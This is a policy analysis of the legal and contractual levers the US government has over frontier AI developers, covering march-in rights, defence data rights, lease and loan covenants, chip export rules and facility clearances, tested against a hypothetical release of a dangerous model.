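In return for leaving the patent with the inventor, the government keeps a "nonexclusive, nontransferable, irrevocable, paid-up license", according to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*. An agency, or a contractor acting for it, can use the invention without paying royalties. The licence mainly saves money, since another federal law already lets the government use any patented invention without permission and limits the owner to suing for compensation. The licence does not always protect the government's suppliers. When Northwestern University sued Moderna over COVID vaccines, Moderna argued that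 such a licence protected it because the federal government had been its customer, but Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna* reports that this defence failed.

The agency that funded an invention may also march in on any of four grounds, which the U.S. Code's *March-in rights* sets out:

1. The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, or is not expected to take them within a reasonable time.
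2. The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
3. They are not reasonably meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
4. The owner never obtained a required promise to manufacture in the United States, or an exclusive licensee has broken one.

The owner keeps the patent, but the agency can then require the owner to license it to a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if the owner refuses.

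A patent owner can lose more by missing a disclosure deadline than through a march-in. According to WSGR, an agency can demand ownership of the patent itself if the recipient does not disclose an invention within two months of hearing about it from the inventor.

### How long a march-in takes

Under *Exercise of march-in rights* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the agency first invites the owner by letter to an informal consultation. The owner has 30 days to respond. After a consultation, the agency has 120 days to start formal proceedings or drop the matter. The formal notice must state the facts and the fields in which the agency might require licences. The owner then has 30 days to object.

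If the objection raises a genuine dispute about the facts, an official investigates. The owner can bring lawyers and question the agency's witnesses. Both sides then have 30 days to submit written arguments, and the agency head has 90 days to decide. If the agency misses that deadline, it can never march in on the same facts and reasons.

These periods add up to 300 days, not counting the investigation. An agency could shorten its own stages but not the owner's.

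The owner then has 60 days to petition the Court of Federal Claims. Under the statute, an appeal suspends the agency's decision only on the first and third grounds, so Congress left agencies free to act at once on a health or safety need. But the regulation suspends every decision against the owner until all appeals end. The executive branch could remove that delay by changing the regulation.

### A dozen petitions, no march-ins

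No agency has ever exercised march-in rights, according to *Intellectual Property* (February 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Agencies have received about a dozen petitions to do so and denied them all.

The first major case concerned Ceprate, a device for separating stem cells from bone marrow. Its maker, CellPro, had infringed Johns Hopkins University's patents, and in 1997 it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to march in. According to JD Supra, NIH refused because Johns Hopkins was making reasonable efforts to bring its own product to market, even if more slowly than CellPro. KEI, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, blames the refusal for CellPro's bankruptcy in *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*, though CellPro had also lost the patent suit. KEI says the petition succeeded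 in one respect, because NIH did not let Johns Hopkins enforce an injunction against Ceprate until regulators had approved the competing device.

Most later petitions were about drug prices. In 2004, after Abbott raised the price of its HIV drug Norvir fivefold, NIH replied that the test was whether patients could get the drug, and that prices were a matter for Congress (Pink Sheet's *Norvir Exclusivity Is Safe; NIH Says "March-In" Test Is Availability, Not Price*). It gave a similar answer in 2023 about Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost $178,000 a year without insurance. According to the AAMC, which represents medical schools, NIH said the drug was widely available and had treated 200,000 patients over a decade. GAO reports that the government also doubted a march-in would lower the price, because the proceedings would be long and the patents had limited time left.

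Fabrazyme, a drug for a rare inherited disease, was a harder case because patients were going without treatment. Contamination had shut down the factory, and the manufacturer was rationing doses. NIH still refused to use its march-in rights in 2010, reasoning that licensing a new manufacturer would not quickly end the shortage, since it would need years of testing and regulatory approval before it could supply anyone.

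Critics of these refusals rely on the Act's definition of practical application, which requires that an invention's benefits be available to the public "on reasonable terms". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*, they argue that an excessive price is not a reasonable term, while their opponents reply that Congress never meant the Act to control prices.

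In December 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft framework that would have let agencies consider price when deciding whether to exercise march-in rights. The Government Accountability Office counted 51,762 comments on the draft. About 91 percent supported it, but about 98 percent of all comments copied a template. All 52 comments from universities opposed it, mostly out of concern that companies might stop licensing inventions that the government could later open to competitors. As of December 2025, the institute had not finished the framework and had no timeline for doing so.

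The framework might not have changed much, because a march-in on federally funded patents may not let a competitor make a product that also depends on private patents. One study that GAO describes found that federally funded patents completely covered only 18 of 883 new drugs.

### The letter to Harvard

The Trump administration came closest to marching in during its wider conflict with Harvard University. On August 8, 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president about a planned march-in and accused the university of failing "to live up to its obligations to the American taxpayer", according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025). According to WSGR, Harvard allegedly did not disclose inventions on time, favour American manufacturing, or put inventions to practical use. Harvard had until September 5 to list its federally funded patents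 and prove that it had complied.

Lutnick skipped the informal consultation and did not give the specific facts that a formal notice requires, as JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* explains. Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* adds that universities already report much of the requested information through a federal database, and suggests the letter may have been meant as pressure. Lisa Ouellette, a patent scholar at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that the letter contained no legal theory, and doubted that it was even an effective punishment because many universities make no money from patents.

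The Commerce Department also lacked authority over many of the inventions it was threatening. Only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, and most of Harvard's federal research money came from other agencies, chiefly NIH. Harvard disputed the accusations. Six months after the letter, GAO reported that no agency had yet marched in.

### Data rights in defence contracts

Patents protect inventions, but officials who want to repair a machine or change a program usually need its drawings, manuals or source code. Defence contracts cover these through data rights, which depend mainly on who paid for development.

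| Category | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government alone | Use, change or publish the material, and give it to anyone for any purpose |
| Government-purpose rights | Public and private money together | Use it freely inside government and share it with other companies for government work, but not for commercial use; normally becomes unlimited after five years |
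| Limited rights (technical data) | Private money alone | Use it inside government, but not to manufacture the item; share it outside only in narrow cases, such as emergency repairs |
| Restricted rights (software) | Private money alone | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and make changes, with little sharing outside |

The two sides can negotiate other terms. The government also gets unlimited rights in the manuals it needs to operate and maintain equipment, except for detailed manufacturing data, no matter who paid for development.

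The government's right to use data does not by itself require the company to deliver it, so the contract must also list what the company will deliver and in what form. A separate clause can let the government order some material later, usually up to three years after it has accepted the finished work.

The table does not cover commercial software. The Pentagon normally accepts the licence the company offers its other customers, unless that licence conflicts with federal law or does not meet the department's needs. For an AI model, the standard licence typically gives access through the developer's servers and includes the developer's usage policy. The Pentagon can negotiate for broader terms, as it did when it sought "any lawful use" terms, but the company has to agree.

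### What the Pentagon could not repair

The Pentagon bought the F-35 fighter without securing much of the technical data that its own technicians or a competing contractor would need for repairs. It had chosen Lockheed Martin to build the aircraft in 2001 and planned to rely heavily on the company to support it. In 2014, Congress's auditors warned that the programme still had no intellectual property strategy.

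By March 2023, the aircraft were fit to fly at least one of their missions only about 55 percent of the time, far below the Pentagon's goals, and more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. The auditors listed missing technical data among the causes, along with delays in setting up repair depots, too few spare parts and poor training. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called the failure to obtain the data "acquisition malpractice".

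The Pentagon owned the planes throughout, so it was in a worse position than the publisher in Grossman and Hart's example, who could have taken the next book to another printer. The Pentagon had the most bargaining power before it chose a winner. Afterwards, Lockheed Martin and its suppliers had little reason to sell their data cheaply. The data protected decades of repair work for them, and they had developed some of it with their own money.

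An agency that buys AI could end up in the same position sooner, because developers replace their models within months, while a fighter design lasts for decades. If the agency has built its work around one model, it may have to renegotiate each time a new version comes out.

### A model built with 30 percent public money

If the Pentagon had paid 30 percent of the cost of developing the imagined venture's dangerous model, it would not own 30 percent of the weights, because neither Bayh-Dole nor the data-rights rules divide ownership in proportion to funding.

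The government's rights depend on which work the public money paid for. If the money covered 30 percent of every part of the project, the whole model would count as developed with mixed funding, as it would at 5 or 95 percent. If it paid only for a separable part, such as a tool that finds flaws in software, the government could claim unlimited rights in that tool but only restricted rights in the rest.

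The government's rights depend just as much on the form of the contract. A developer that plans to sell its model to the public could argue that the model is commercial software and that the Pentagon therefore gets only the standard licence, despite its contribution. The Pentagon also buys AI prototypes through "other transaction" agreements. These fall outside Bayh-Dole and the standard data-rights clauses, so the government has whatever rights it negotiates. OpenAI's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in 2025 took this form.

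The table assumes an ordinary defence development contract with mixed funding throughout, and software that does not count as commercial.

| Asset | What the government holds by default | What it would need to write into the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | A free licence to inventions made under the contract, and march-in rights over them | A licence to older patents that the model also depends on |
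| Source code | Government-purpose rights in code written under the contract; narrower rights in the developer's older code | Delivery of the code for training and running the model, with instructions that let another team use it |
| Training data | Government-purpose rights in technical data created under the contract; nothing in outside material that the developer had no right to pass on | Delivery of the data where lawful, or records of its sources and filtering, and access for inspection |
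| Weights | Probably government-purpose rights, but no copy | Delivery of the weights by a fixed date, with rights to run, test and change them, and the same for later versions |

The entry for weights includes "probably" because the Pentagon's definitions predate large AI models. Weights could count as software, since a model cannot run without them, or as technical data, since they are recorded numbers. The government would have similar rights either way if funding were mixed, but if funding were purely private, the classification would determine whether the limited or the restricted category applied.

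Bayh-Dole covers inventions that are or may be patentable, which could include a new training method but probably not the model weights it produces. Copyright protection for weights is also doubtful, because US law requires a human author and a training run sets the weights automatically. Developers therefore protect weights mainly by keeping them secret, so the government needs a developer's agreement to deliver a copy if it wants one.

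### More users, no fewer releases

A march-in gives another party a licence to use an invention. If the Pentagon marched in on the developer's patented training method, another company could use the method, and the developer could still release its own model. The other company would receive no weights, unpublished code or computing power. It might not need the licence, because many firms leave their most important inventions unpatented. GAO notes that some do so because patents expire.

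The first of the four grounds could count against a cautious developer. A company that withholds a federally funded invention because it is dangerous has arguably failed to put it to practical use, and a competitor could petition for a licence on that basis. Agencies can refuse such petitions and always have. But the law gives them no power to march in on a company for releasing an invention too early.

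The health and safety ground lets an agency respond to a danger only by licensing the invention more widely, which would help if the invention were itself a safeguard. For example, if a developer had patented a federally funded method for detecting when a model was helping to build a weapon, and refused to license it to competitors, the agency could use its march-in rights to spread the method across the industry. However, the appeals might continue until after the models it was meant to protect had gone out of use.

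Data rights also widen access. Government-purpose rights let an agency pass code to a second contractor, but they do not stop the first from selling the product. The government could use patents to restrain a release only if it owned one itself, for example because the developer had failed to disclose an invention. It could then ask a court to stop the developer from using the invention, but it rarely sues to enforce its patents. In its best-known recent attempt, over Gilead's HIV prevention drugs, a jury found the government's patents invalid in 2023. The developer could also avoid the patent by switching to another method.

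A funding contract could forbid release until the model had passed certain tests. This would give the government a contractual veto over release, even if it had no rights in the code or weights.

### When a copy of the weights would matter

A copy of the weights would help most with SEE. Officials could use it to test whether the model can break into well-defended networks, without relying on the developer's choice of tests or waiting for access to its servers. They could also retrain their copy to remove its refusals, which can hide what a model can do. For the copy to be useful before a release, the contract would have to require delivery as soon as training ended, or at set points during training, because a copy delivered with the final invoice could arrive months after the public launch.

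Officials could also alter the safeguards on their own copy, but this would not change the version everyone else used. Having a copy would not let them stop a release either, because the developer would keep its own.

On RUN, the copy would matter if the developer went bankrupt, withdrew the model or refused to serve the government. An agency that depended on the model could keep running the version it had if it also had suitable chips, the developer's software for running the model, and engineers who understood both. Like the Pentagon with its F-35s, it might be able to operate the model for a while but not maintain it. Taking over the developer's service to other customers, such as hospitals, would require separate powers.

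Every extra copy also gives thieves another target. One solution is escrow, in which an independent custodian stores the weights and code and hands them over only after a specified event, such as the end of support. Software buyers have long used this arrangement for source code. Under US bankruptcy law, a customer with a licence to intellectual property can often keep that licence and its rights under a related escrow agreement after the supplier goes bankrupt.

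Someone would have to check what the custodian holds, because an encrypted file without the key, or last year's weights without the software to run them, would be useless. The agency could require the developer to deposit each new version before deploying it, and have outside engineers test once or twice a year whether the model runs from the stored files alone.

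## Conditions attached to land, loans and chips

A government that paid for none of a developer's research has no march-in or data rights over the results, but it may still own the land, lend the money or control the chips that the developer depends on, and it can attach conditions to each. In a lease or loan, these conditions are covenants, which are promises to do or not do something. A company that breaks a covenant is in default, and the landlord may end the lease or the lender may demand immediate repayment. A grant can carry a clawback, which obliges the recipient to return the money. A country that controls exports can license chips to a foreign buyer on terms that restrict who may use them.

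A landlord could include a lease condition on model releases as easily as one on wetlands. The US government came closest to doing this in an executive order that was in force for about six months.

### President Biden's terms for tenants

Six days before he left office in January 2025, President Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites for frontier data centres. His order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), listed terms that the departments had to include in leases or contracts, as far as their legal powers allowed.

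| Subject | What the tenant would have to do | Relevant test case |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for physical, cyber and supply-chain security, including the protection of weights | None, though it makes theft harder |
| Evaluation | Sign a memorandum with the Commerce Department to facilitate evaluations of models developed, run or stored at the site | SEE |
| Government use | Give the government access to models for national security work at market rates or better | RUN, in part |
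| Investors | Report sources of capital and limit the role of anyone the departments consider a security risk | None |
| Building and power | Aim to start building by January 2026, pay all costs and obtain enough new clean power | None |

None of these terms gave the government a veto over a release. The evaluation term would have helped officials learn what a model could do, but the order set no pass mark and no consequence for a bad result. A memorandum of understanding also often records intentions without creating legally enforceable duties.

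Another weakness of the evaluation term was that it applied only to private parties that had a contract with one of the two departments and were "owning or operating" the data centre. The order allowed one company to own the data centre, another to operate it and others to work there. In the imagined venture, the builder would have signed the memorandum, but the developer would not have had to. The builder could not have given officials the model, because the developer would have held it.

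### What replaced them

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025. The White House objected to the order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements" in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The revocation also removed the security and evaluation terms. Trump's own order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers developers federal land, faster permits and possibly loans or grants, and sets no terms about models.

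The new order may even discourage agencies from adding terms. Federal aid does not trigger an environmental review if the agency lacks substantial control over how the project uses it, and the order presumes the agency lacks that control whenever the aid is below 50 percent of the project's cost. An agency that wrote detailed operating conditions into a loan might give the project's opponents grounds to challenge that presumption.

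No tenant ever came under Biden's terms, because the Energy Department only started inviting bids in September 2025. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* compares the invitations for four sites. The department offers the land "as is, where is", and the tenant must build, operate and eventually dismantle the project. The department's April *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) had similarly suggested that tenants might bear all costs and liabilities.

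In its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department prohibits "entities of concern" and asks bidders about their foreign connections. The listed objectives include secure computing infrastructure, support for the neighbouring national laboratory and low risk to the government, but none concerns the testing or release of models. The department also has little besides land to trade for a say over models. Applicants alone would fund the leases, according to the *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers* announcement, and Perkins Coie notes that none of the four invitations includes a federal purchase.

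The Department of Energy can still ask for more, because the winning bidders have to negotiate their leases. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the department chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River in South Carolina. At Paducah, where Brookfield will run the campus, the department expects construction to finish in 2031. A covenant on AI models in the Paducah lease would have to bind a developer the department has not named and make sense for models nobody has yet designed.

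Military land comes with a much stronger right. Trump's order tells the Pentagon to lease sites under 10 U.S.C. 2667, which requires each lease to let the military revoke it at any time, unless the responsible secretary finds that omitting this clause would serve national defence or the public interest. But few banks would lend billions of dollars for a building on land whose lease could be revoked without warning, so the secretary would probably have to drop or limit the clause to get a large data centre built.

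### What public lenders ask for

The Energy Department's 2010 loan agreement with Tesla is public because Tesla filed it with securities regulators. The department lent Tesla $465 million, mainly to build its Model S electric car. Tesla had to follow an agreed business plan, pass financial tests and accept limits on new debt, mergers, dividends and new lines of business. Until a year after the Model S project was complete, Tesla would also have been in default if Elon Musk and his affiliates had kept less than 65 percent of the shares they held at signing.

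These covenants protected the government's money and kept the founder committed. The lender did not need a covenant on the car's safety, because a separate regulator set safety standards for cars. A public lender that copied such an agreement for an AI project would rely on a product regulator that may not exist.

Tesla repaid the loan in May 2013, nine years early, and the covenants ended with the debt. A developer or data centre company with access to private capital could escape a safety covenant by repaying early too. To prevent this, the lender would have to restrict early repayment or write the covenant so that it outlasts the loan.

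Grant conditions can apply beyond the project being funded. Under the CHIPS Act, a company that takes a grant to build a chip plant in the United States must not materially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The rule also covers the company's affiliates, and if it is broken, the Commerce Department can recover the whole grant. A similar clause in a grant to an AI developer for one data centre could restrict what it does at others.

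But a later administration can waive such terms. Intel's 2024 grant agreement restricted the sale of its foundry business, but the 2025 share deal discharged most of the company's grant obligations.

### Terms on chips sent abroad

The United States has required licences for advanced chips bound for the Gulf since 2023. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The public knows these requirements only in outline, because US law generally keeps export licences confidential.

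An earlier scheme, from October 2024, gives some idea of what the US government wants. It let data centres in certain countries qualify in advance to receive chips if they met high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Such terms make it harder to steal chips or weights, or to divert computing power to China. The published descriptions of the Gulf deals do not mention any US right to approve the models that customers train there.

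A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China comes closer to regulating the model itself. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case if the exporter makes certain promises. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will, without the department's approval, transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence.

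Read literally, this could restrict some releases. A Chinese developer that trained a model on rented H200s and then published the weights would be transferring them to users not named in the licence. But the restriction depends on who receives the weights, not on whether the model is dangerous. The clause also appears not to cover a developer that bought the chips for itself and rented none out. US officials could penalise an exporter that lied, or refuse the next licence, but they could not easily retrieve chips or weights from China.

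Chinese companies can also rent American chips in third countries, which led the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, to issue a remote-access rule in November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on physical shipments.

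According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the combined capacity of 760 H200s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

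The rule also covers later changes of use, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. A lease covenant, by contrast, binds only the companies that agree to it. But the rule controls who gets computing power, so the operator of a data centre with no Chinese customers can train and release any model without breaking the rule.

The Commerce Department has been reluctant to shut down data centres that are already running. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that licence requirements also apply to Chinese-owned companies outside China, but that "bona fide operators" of existing data centres did not have to stop using their chips for the time being. It did not define "bona fide operators" (Holland & Knight, 2026). The November rule gives operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold 90 days, until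 mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not obtain one may face limits on future exports.

### Passing a condition down to the developer

In the imagined venture, the agencies have contracts only with the builder. If the lease prohibited dangerous models from leaving the site, the developer could release one anyway, and the landlord could sue only the builder.

The agencies could close this gap before they sign:

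1. The lease and the loan forbid the builder to supply computing power to any developer that has not accepted the safety terms.
2. The builder includes those terms in its contract with the developer.
3. The developer also signs a short agreement with the agencies, so that they can take it to court themselves.
4. Any affiliate or outside company that receives the weights accepts the same terms before it gets them.

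The direct agreement matters because the builder would be a poor enforcer. It depends on the developer's rent and may have no staff who can evaluate a model. A loan to an electric utility, such as those in the Energy Department's $26.5 billion package, is even further removed from the developer, since the utility sells power to the data centre and may never deal with the developer.

The terms must also cover the model after the developer moves it off the site. A covenant that covers only work "at the site" would stop applying to the model once the developer copied the weights to another data centre, which might take hours. Moving a large training run is much harder, because the developer needs a similar quantity of chips and power elsewhere. The landlord therefore has most leverage before training starts. It could refuse to let a large run begin until the developer promises to submit the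 finished model for testing, wherever the model later runs.

The developer might challenge such a broad condition on free-speech grounds. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use funding conditions to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme. The developer could argue that publishing a model is speech, and the government could answer that it was regulating a dangerous capability of a model trained on government property. No court has settled the question for AI models.

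A developer that disliked the terms could also build on private land, so an agency that imposed them alone might lose the project. The terms would be harder to avoid if every federal lease and loan included them, but they still would not bind developers that needed neither.

### When the remedy is too heavy

The agencies could do all this and the developer could still intend to release its dangerous model in ten days. Evicting the builder or calling in its loan would not affect a copy of the weights in another data centre.

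Both remedies would also take too long. Large leases usually give the tenant and its banks written notice and a month or more to correct a breach. If the lender called the loan, the builder's other lenders could probably call theirs, because loan agreements commonly treat a default on one large debt as a default on the rest. The builder might then file for bankruptcy, which would generally bar both agencies from acting without the court's permission. Thousands of workers and customers could suffer because of the developer's decision.

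Public lenders have kept borrowers going after they broke loan terms, even when only money was at stake. In late 2010, the solar panel maker Solyndra broke a term of its $535 million federally backed loan. The Energy Department restructured the loan to keep the company operating, and agreed that private investors who put in another $75 million would be repaid first. Solyndra went bankrupt in September 2011, still owing about $528 million.

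The department used a milder remedy with the electric carmaker Fisker. In 2011, after Fisker missed its targets, the department stopped paying out the loan, having disbursed $192 million of a planned $529 million. The government still lost about $139 million, but it could have lost far more if it had paid out the full loan.

A government that supplies an AI developer with money, land or chips could copy this by releasing them in stages, with each stage depending on the developer's conduct so far. The phased lease at Savannah River would suit such an arrangement. The government can credibly threaten to withhold the next stage because doing so would not shut down anything already running, but the threat weakens as the project nears completion.

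For STOP, the better remedy is a court order holding the developer to its promise not to release the model. The agencies could seek one within days, but only if the developer had signed an agreement with them that covered releases.

Conditions could do more on SEE, because a covenant can require the developer to share test results and give evaluators access long before a release. On CHANGE, a covenant could set minimum safeguards, though officials would have to notice when the developer fell short. On RUN, the agencies could require the developer to give months of notice before cutting off a model that hospitals use, and the loan agreement could let the lender replace the building's operator if it was failing.

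## Facility clearances and foreign-ownership agreements

A company that wants to do classified work for the US government needs a facility clearance, which is a government finding that it may handle classified information. Agencies have to negotiate security conditions into each lease or loan, but a clearance comes with a standard set of rules for staff, buildings and networks, along with regular inspections. If the company has foreign owners, it may also have to accept directors whom the government approves.

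### Getting and keeping a clearance

Under the eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for a facility clearance, and cannot apply on its own. The sponsorship must be based on work that requires access to classified information. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its most senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all qualify for personal clearances.

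A cleared company must train its cleared employees every year, watch for insiders who might leak secrets, report security violations, and share classified information only with cleared people who need it. It needs a separate approval to store classified material on its own premises. According to Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, the agency in charge handles about 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance applications a year, returns 67 percent as incomplete and publishes no processing time.

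That agency is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, which covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and had 479 people to do so in fiscal 2025. By default, DCSA should review a facility every 12 months if it holds classified material or has a foreign-ownership agreement, and every 18 months otherwise. It completed 3,618 reviews in fiscal 2023, when 9,611 facilities were due for one, and 4,634 in fiscal 2025. Officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses for every year a review is late.

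DCSA can suspend a company's clearance if it stops protecting secrets adequately. The company then cannot bid for or win new classified contracts, and it can continue existing ones only if the contracting agency agrees. If the company cannot or will not fix the problem, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Losing its clearance could ruin a company that depends on defence contracts, but a developer that sells mostly to businesses and consumers would lose only a small part of its income.

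### Five agreements for foreign owners

DCSA also checks companies for foreign influence. Under the eCFR rules, a company is under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose secrets or disrupt classified work. That power may come from shares, a loan or a contract. The company cannot get a clearance until it and DCSA agree on measures to contain the influence. For foreign shareholders, the rules describe five such measures, listed here from lightest to heaviest.

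| Agreement | When DCSA may accept it | Who sits on the board | What the foreign owner may still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner cannot elect a director | The existing directors, who certify each year that the owner has no access to secrets | Whatever its shares let it vote on |
| Security control agreement | The owner is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company | The owner's representatives and at least one cleared American outsider | Business matters, through its votes and directors |
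| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | The owner's representatives, and a larger number of cleared American outsiders | Business matters, but without a majority on the board |
| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | Cleared Americans who cast the owner's votes | At most a few matters, such as mergers, large asset sales, mortgages, dissolution and bankruptcy |
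| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | Cleared Americans who hold legal title to the owner's shares | The same few matters |

According to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), DCSA gives the agencies that have contracts with the company 30 days to object before it approves the agreement. A company under a special security agreement generally also needs a finding that its access to top secret and other specially protected information serves the national interest. Companies under a proxy agreement or voting trust don't need this finding, because the foreign owner has given up nearly all control. These two arrangements work almost identically, except that only the voting trust transfers legal title. Lawyers writing in Corporate Compliance Insights nevertheless rank the proxy agreement as more intrusive.

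The outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens living in the country, with no earlier ties to the company or its owner. Under every agreement except the board resolution, they sit with cleared executives on a permanent board security committee, which meets with DCSA at least once a year. According to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, they must also ensure that any known attempt to violate the agreement is reported to DCSA. This duty is an exception to a director's usual confidentiality, but it covers only breaches of security, export and contract rules, so it might not apply to a dangerous model.

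Britain's BAE Systems wholly owns its American subsidiary, BAE Systems, Inc., under a special security agreement. The parent has representatives on the subsidiary's board, but they cannot see its classified work unless the US government permits it. The board also includes American outside directors, one of whom, former Homeland Security secretary Michael Chertoff, became chairman in 2012.

More than 600 cleared facilities had measures to contain foreign influence in 2022, according to Holland & Knight (2022). That would be about 5 percent of the facilities cleared today.

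### Cleared work at AI companies

Companies are not allowed to advertise their clearances, so outsiders mostly have to infer who holds one. For example, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a 2022 Pentagon contract for cloud computing at every level of classification, and they need clearances to perform it.

OpenAI has an industrial security team that gets employees the clearances they need for classified programmes, according to its job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist*. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will help the government use its models, with cleared safety researchers involved. These people could notice misuse that uncleared colleagues would not see. The promise comes from OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and the clearance rules would not have required it.

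A developer can also supply a model to a classified network through other companies, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2024 through the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud. The companies that run the classified system need clearances, but the developer's staff need them only if they handle classified information.

Foreign investment could make the ownership agreements necessary. SoftBank owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and MGX, which Abu Dhabi backs, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's foundation appoints its directors, so SoftBank cannot elect one by voting its shares. A board resolution might therefore be enough to address SoftBank's stake. But SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will be OpenAI's landlord in Ohio. If OpenAI wanted to do classified work there, DCSA could ask it to change the lease or physically separate that work from the rest. DCSA may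 also refuse a clearance if it cannot identify the foreign investors behind an investment fund's stake of 5 percent or more.

Suppose a foreign state fund bought shares in the imagined developer, which has nine directors and a facility clearance. If the fund held 8 percent of the shares and had no right to a board seat, a board resolution might be enough. If it could appoint one director, the developer would probably have to add at least one cleared outside director. If it bought 60 percent and kept three seats under a special security agreement, the board would need at least four outside directors.

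The developer could limit the effect by putting its classified work in a subsidiary. DCSA assesses parents and subsidiaries separately, and may clear a subsidiary while formally excluding the parent from the subsidiary's classified information. The outside directors would then sit on the subsidiary's board, while the parent's board would still decide what to train and release.

### Extending security rules to more companies

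On May 7, 2026, the Pentagon proposed to apply the foreign-ownership rules to many contractors that do only unclassified work. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) explains that these contractors would have to disclose who ultimately owns them and, where necessary, accept measures to contain foreign influence.

The 2019 law behind the proposal covers contracts above $5 million but generally excludes commercial products and services, according to GAO. A developer that sells its ordinary model to the Pentagon might therefore be exempt from the rule, while one that builds a special military version probably would not be.

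DCSA's *Section 847 Expanding FOCI 2024* forecasts that the number of companies the agency has to check would rise from 2,500 to 43,000. Its threat analysts would review 4,300 foreign-influence cases a year, up from about 200, and the number of analysts would grow from 10 to 80. Each analyst would handle about 54 cases a year instead of 20, with 12 days for each instead of 25.

Other proposals concern AI developers with or without government contracts. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of frontier developers should be "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". A draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire licensed auditors, according to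 Cybersecurity Dive. The auditors would check compliance with the bill's transparency requirements, so they might reveal weak security without the power to correct it.

Applying the full clearance rules to model weights would make the weights harder to steal. Everyone able to copy them would need a background check, developers would have to report suspicious approaches to staff, and federal inspectors would examine the networks.

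### A release outside the cleared rooms

Suppose the imagined developer holds a clearance because 40 of its engineers run a version of its model for the Pentagon. Its other employees, who have no clearances, built the dangerous model that the company plans to release in ten days. DCSA can inspect the engineers' offices and the classified network, but it has no say over the public release, which involves neither.

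Officials could threaten to suspend the clearance anyway, but the rules tie suspension to protecting secrets, and the developer could accept the loss. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in March 2026 was harsher than a revoked clearance because it also covered unclassified work. Anthropic still released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which stayed available until the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June, according to Fortune (2026).

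The lever does a little better on SEE. Some dangerous abilities are hard to test without clearances because the correct answers are secret. Since 2024, for example, Anthropic has let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, test what Claude reveals about nuclear weapons. But Anthropic agreed to those tests, and a clearance does not give DCSA a right to run its own.

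On CHANGE, the rules could require the developer to strengthen its physical and network security, but not the model's safeguards. On RUN, revoking the clearance would take away the Pentagon's cleared operator without providing a replacement.

### Would a wider definition bring the weights inside?

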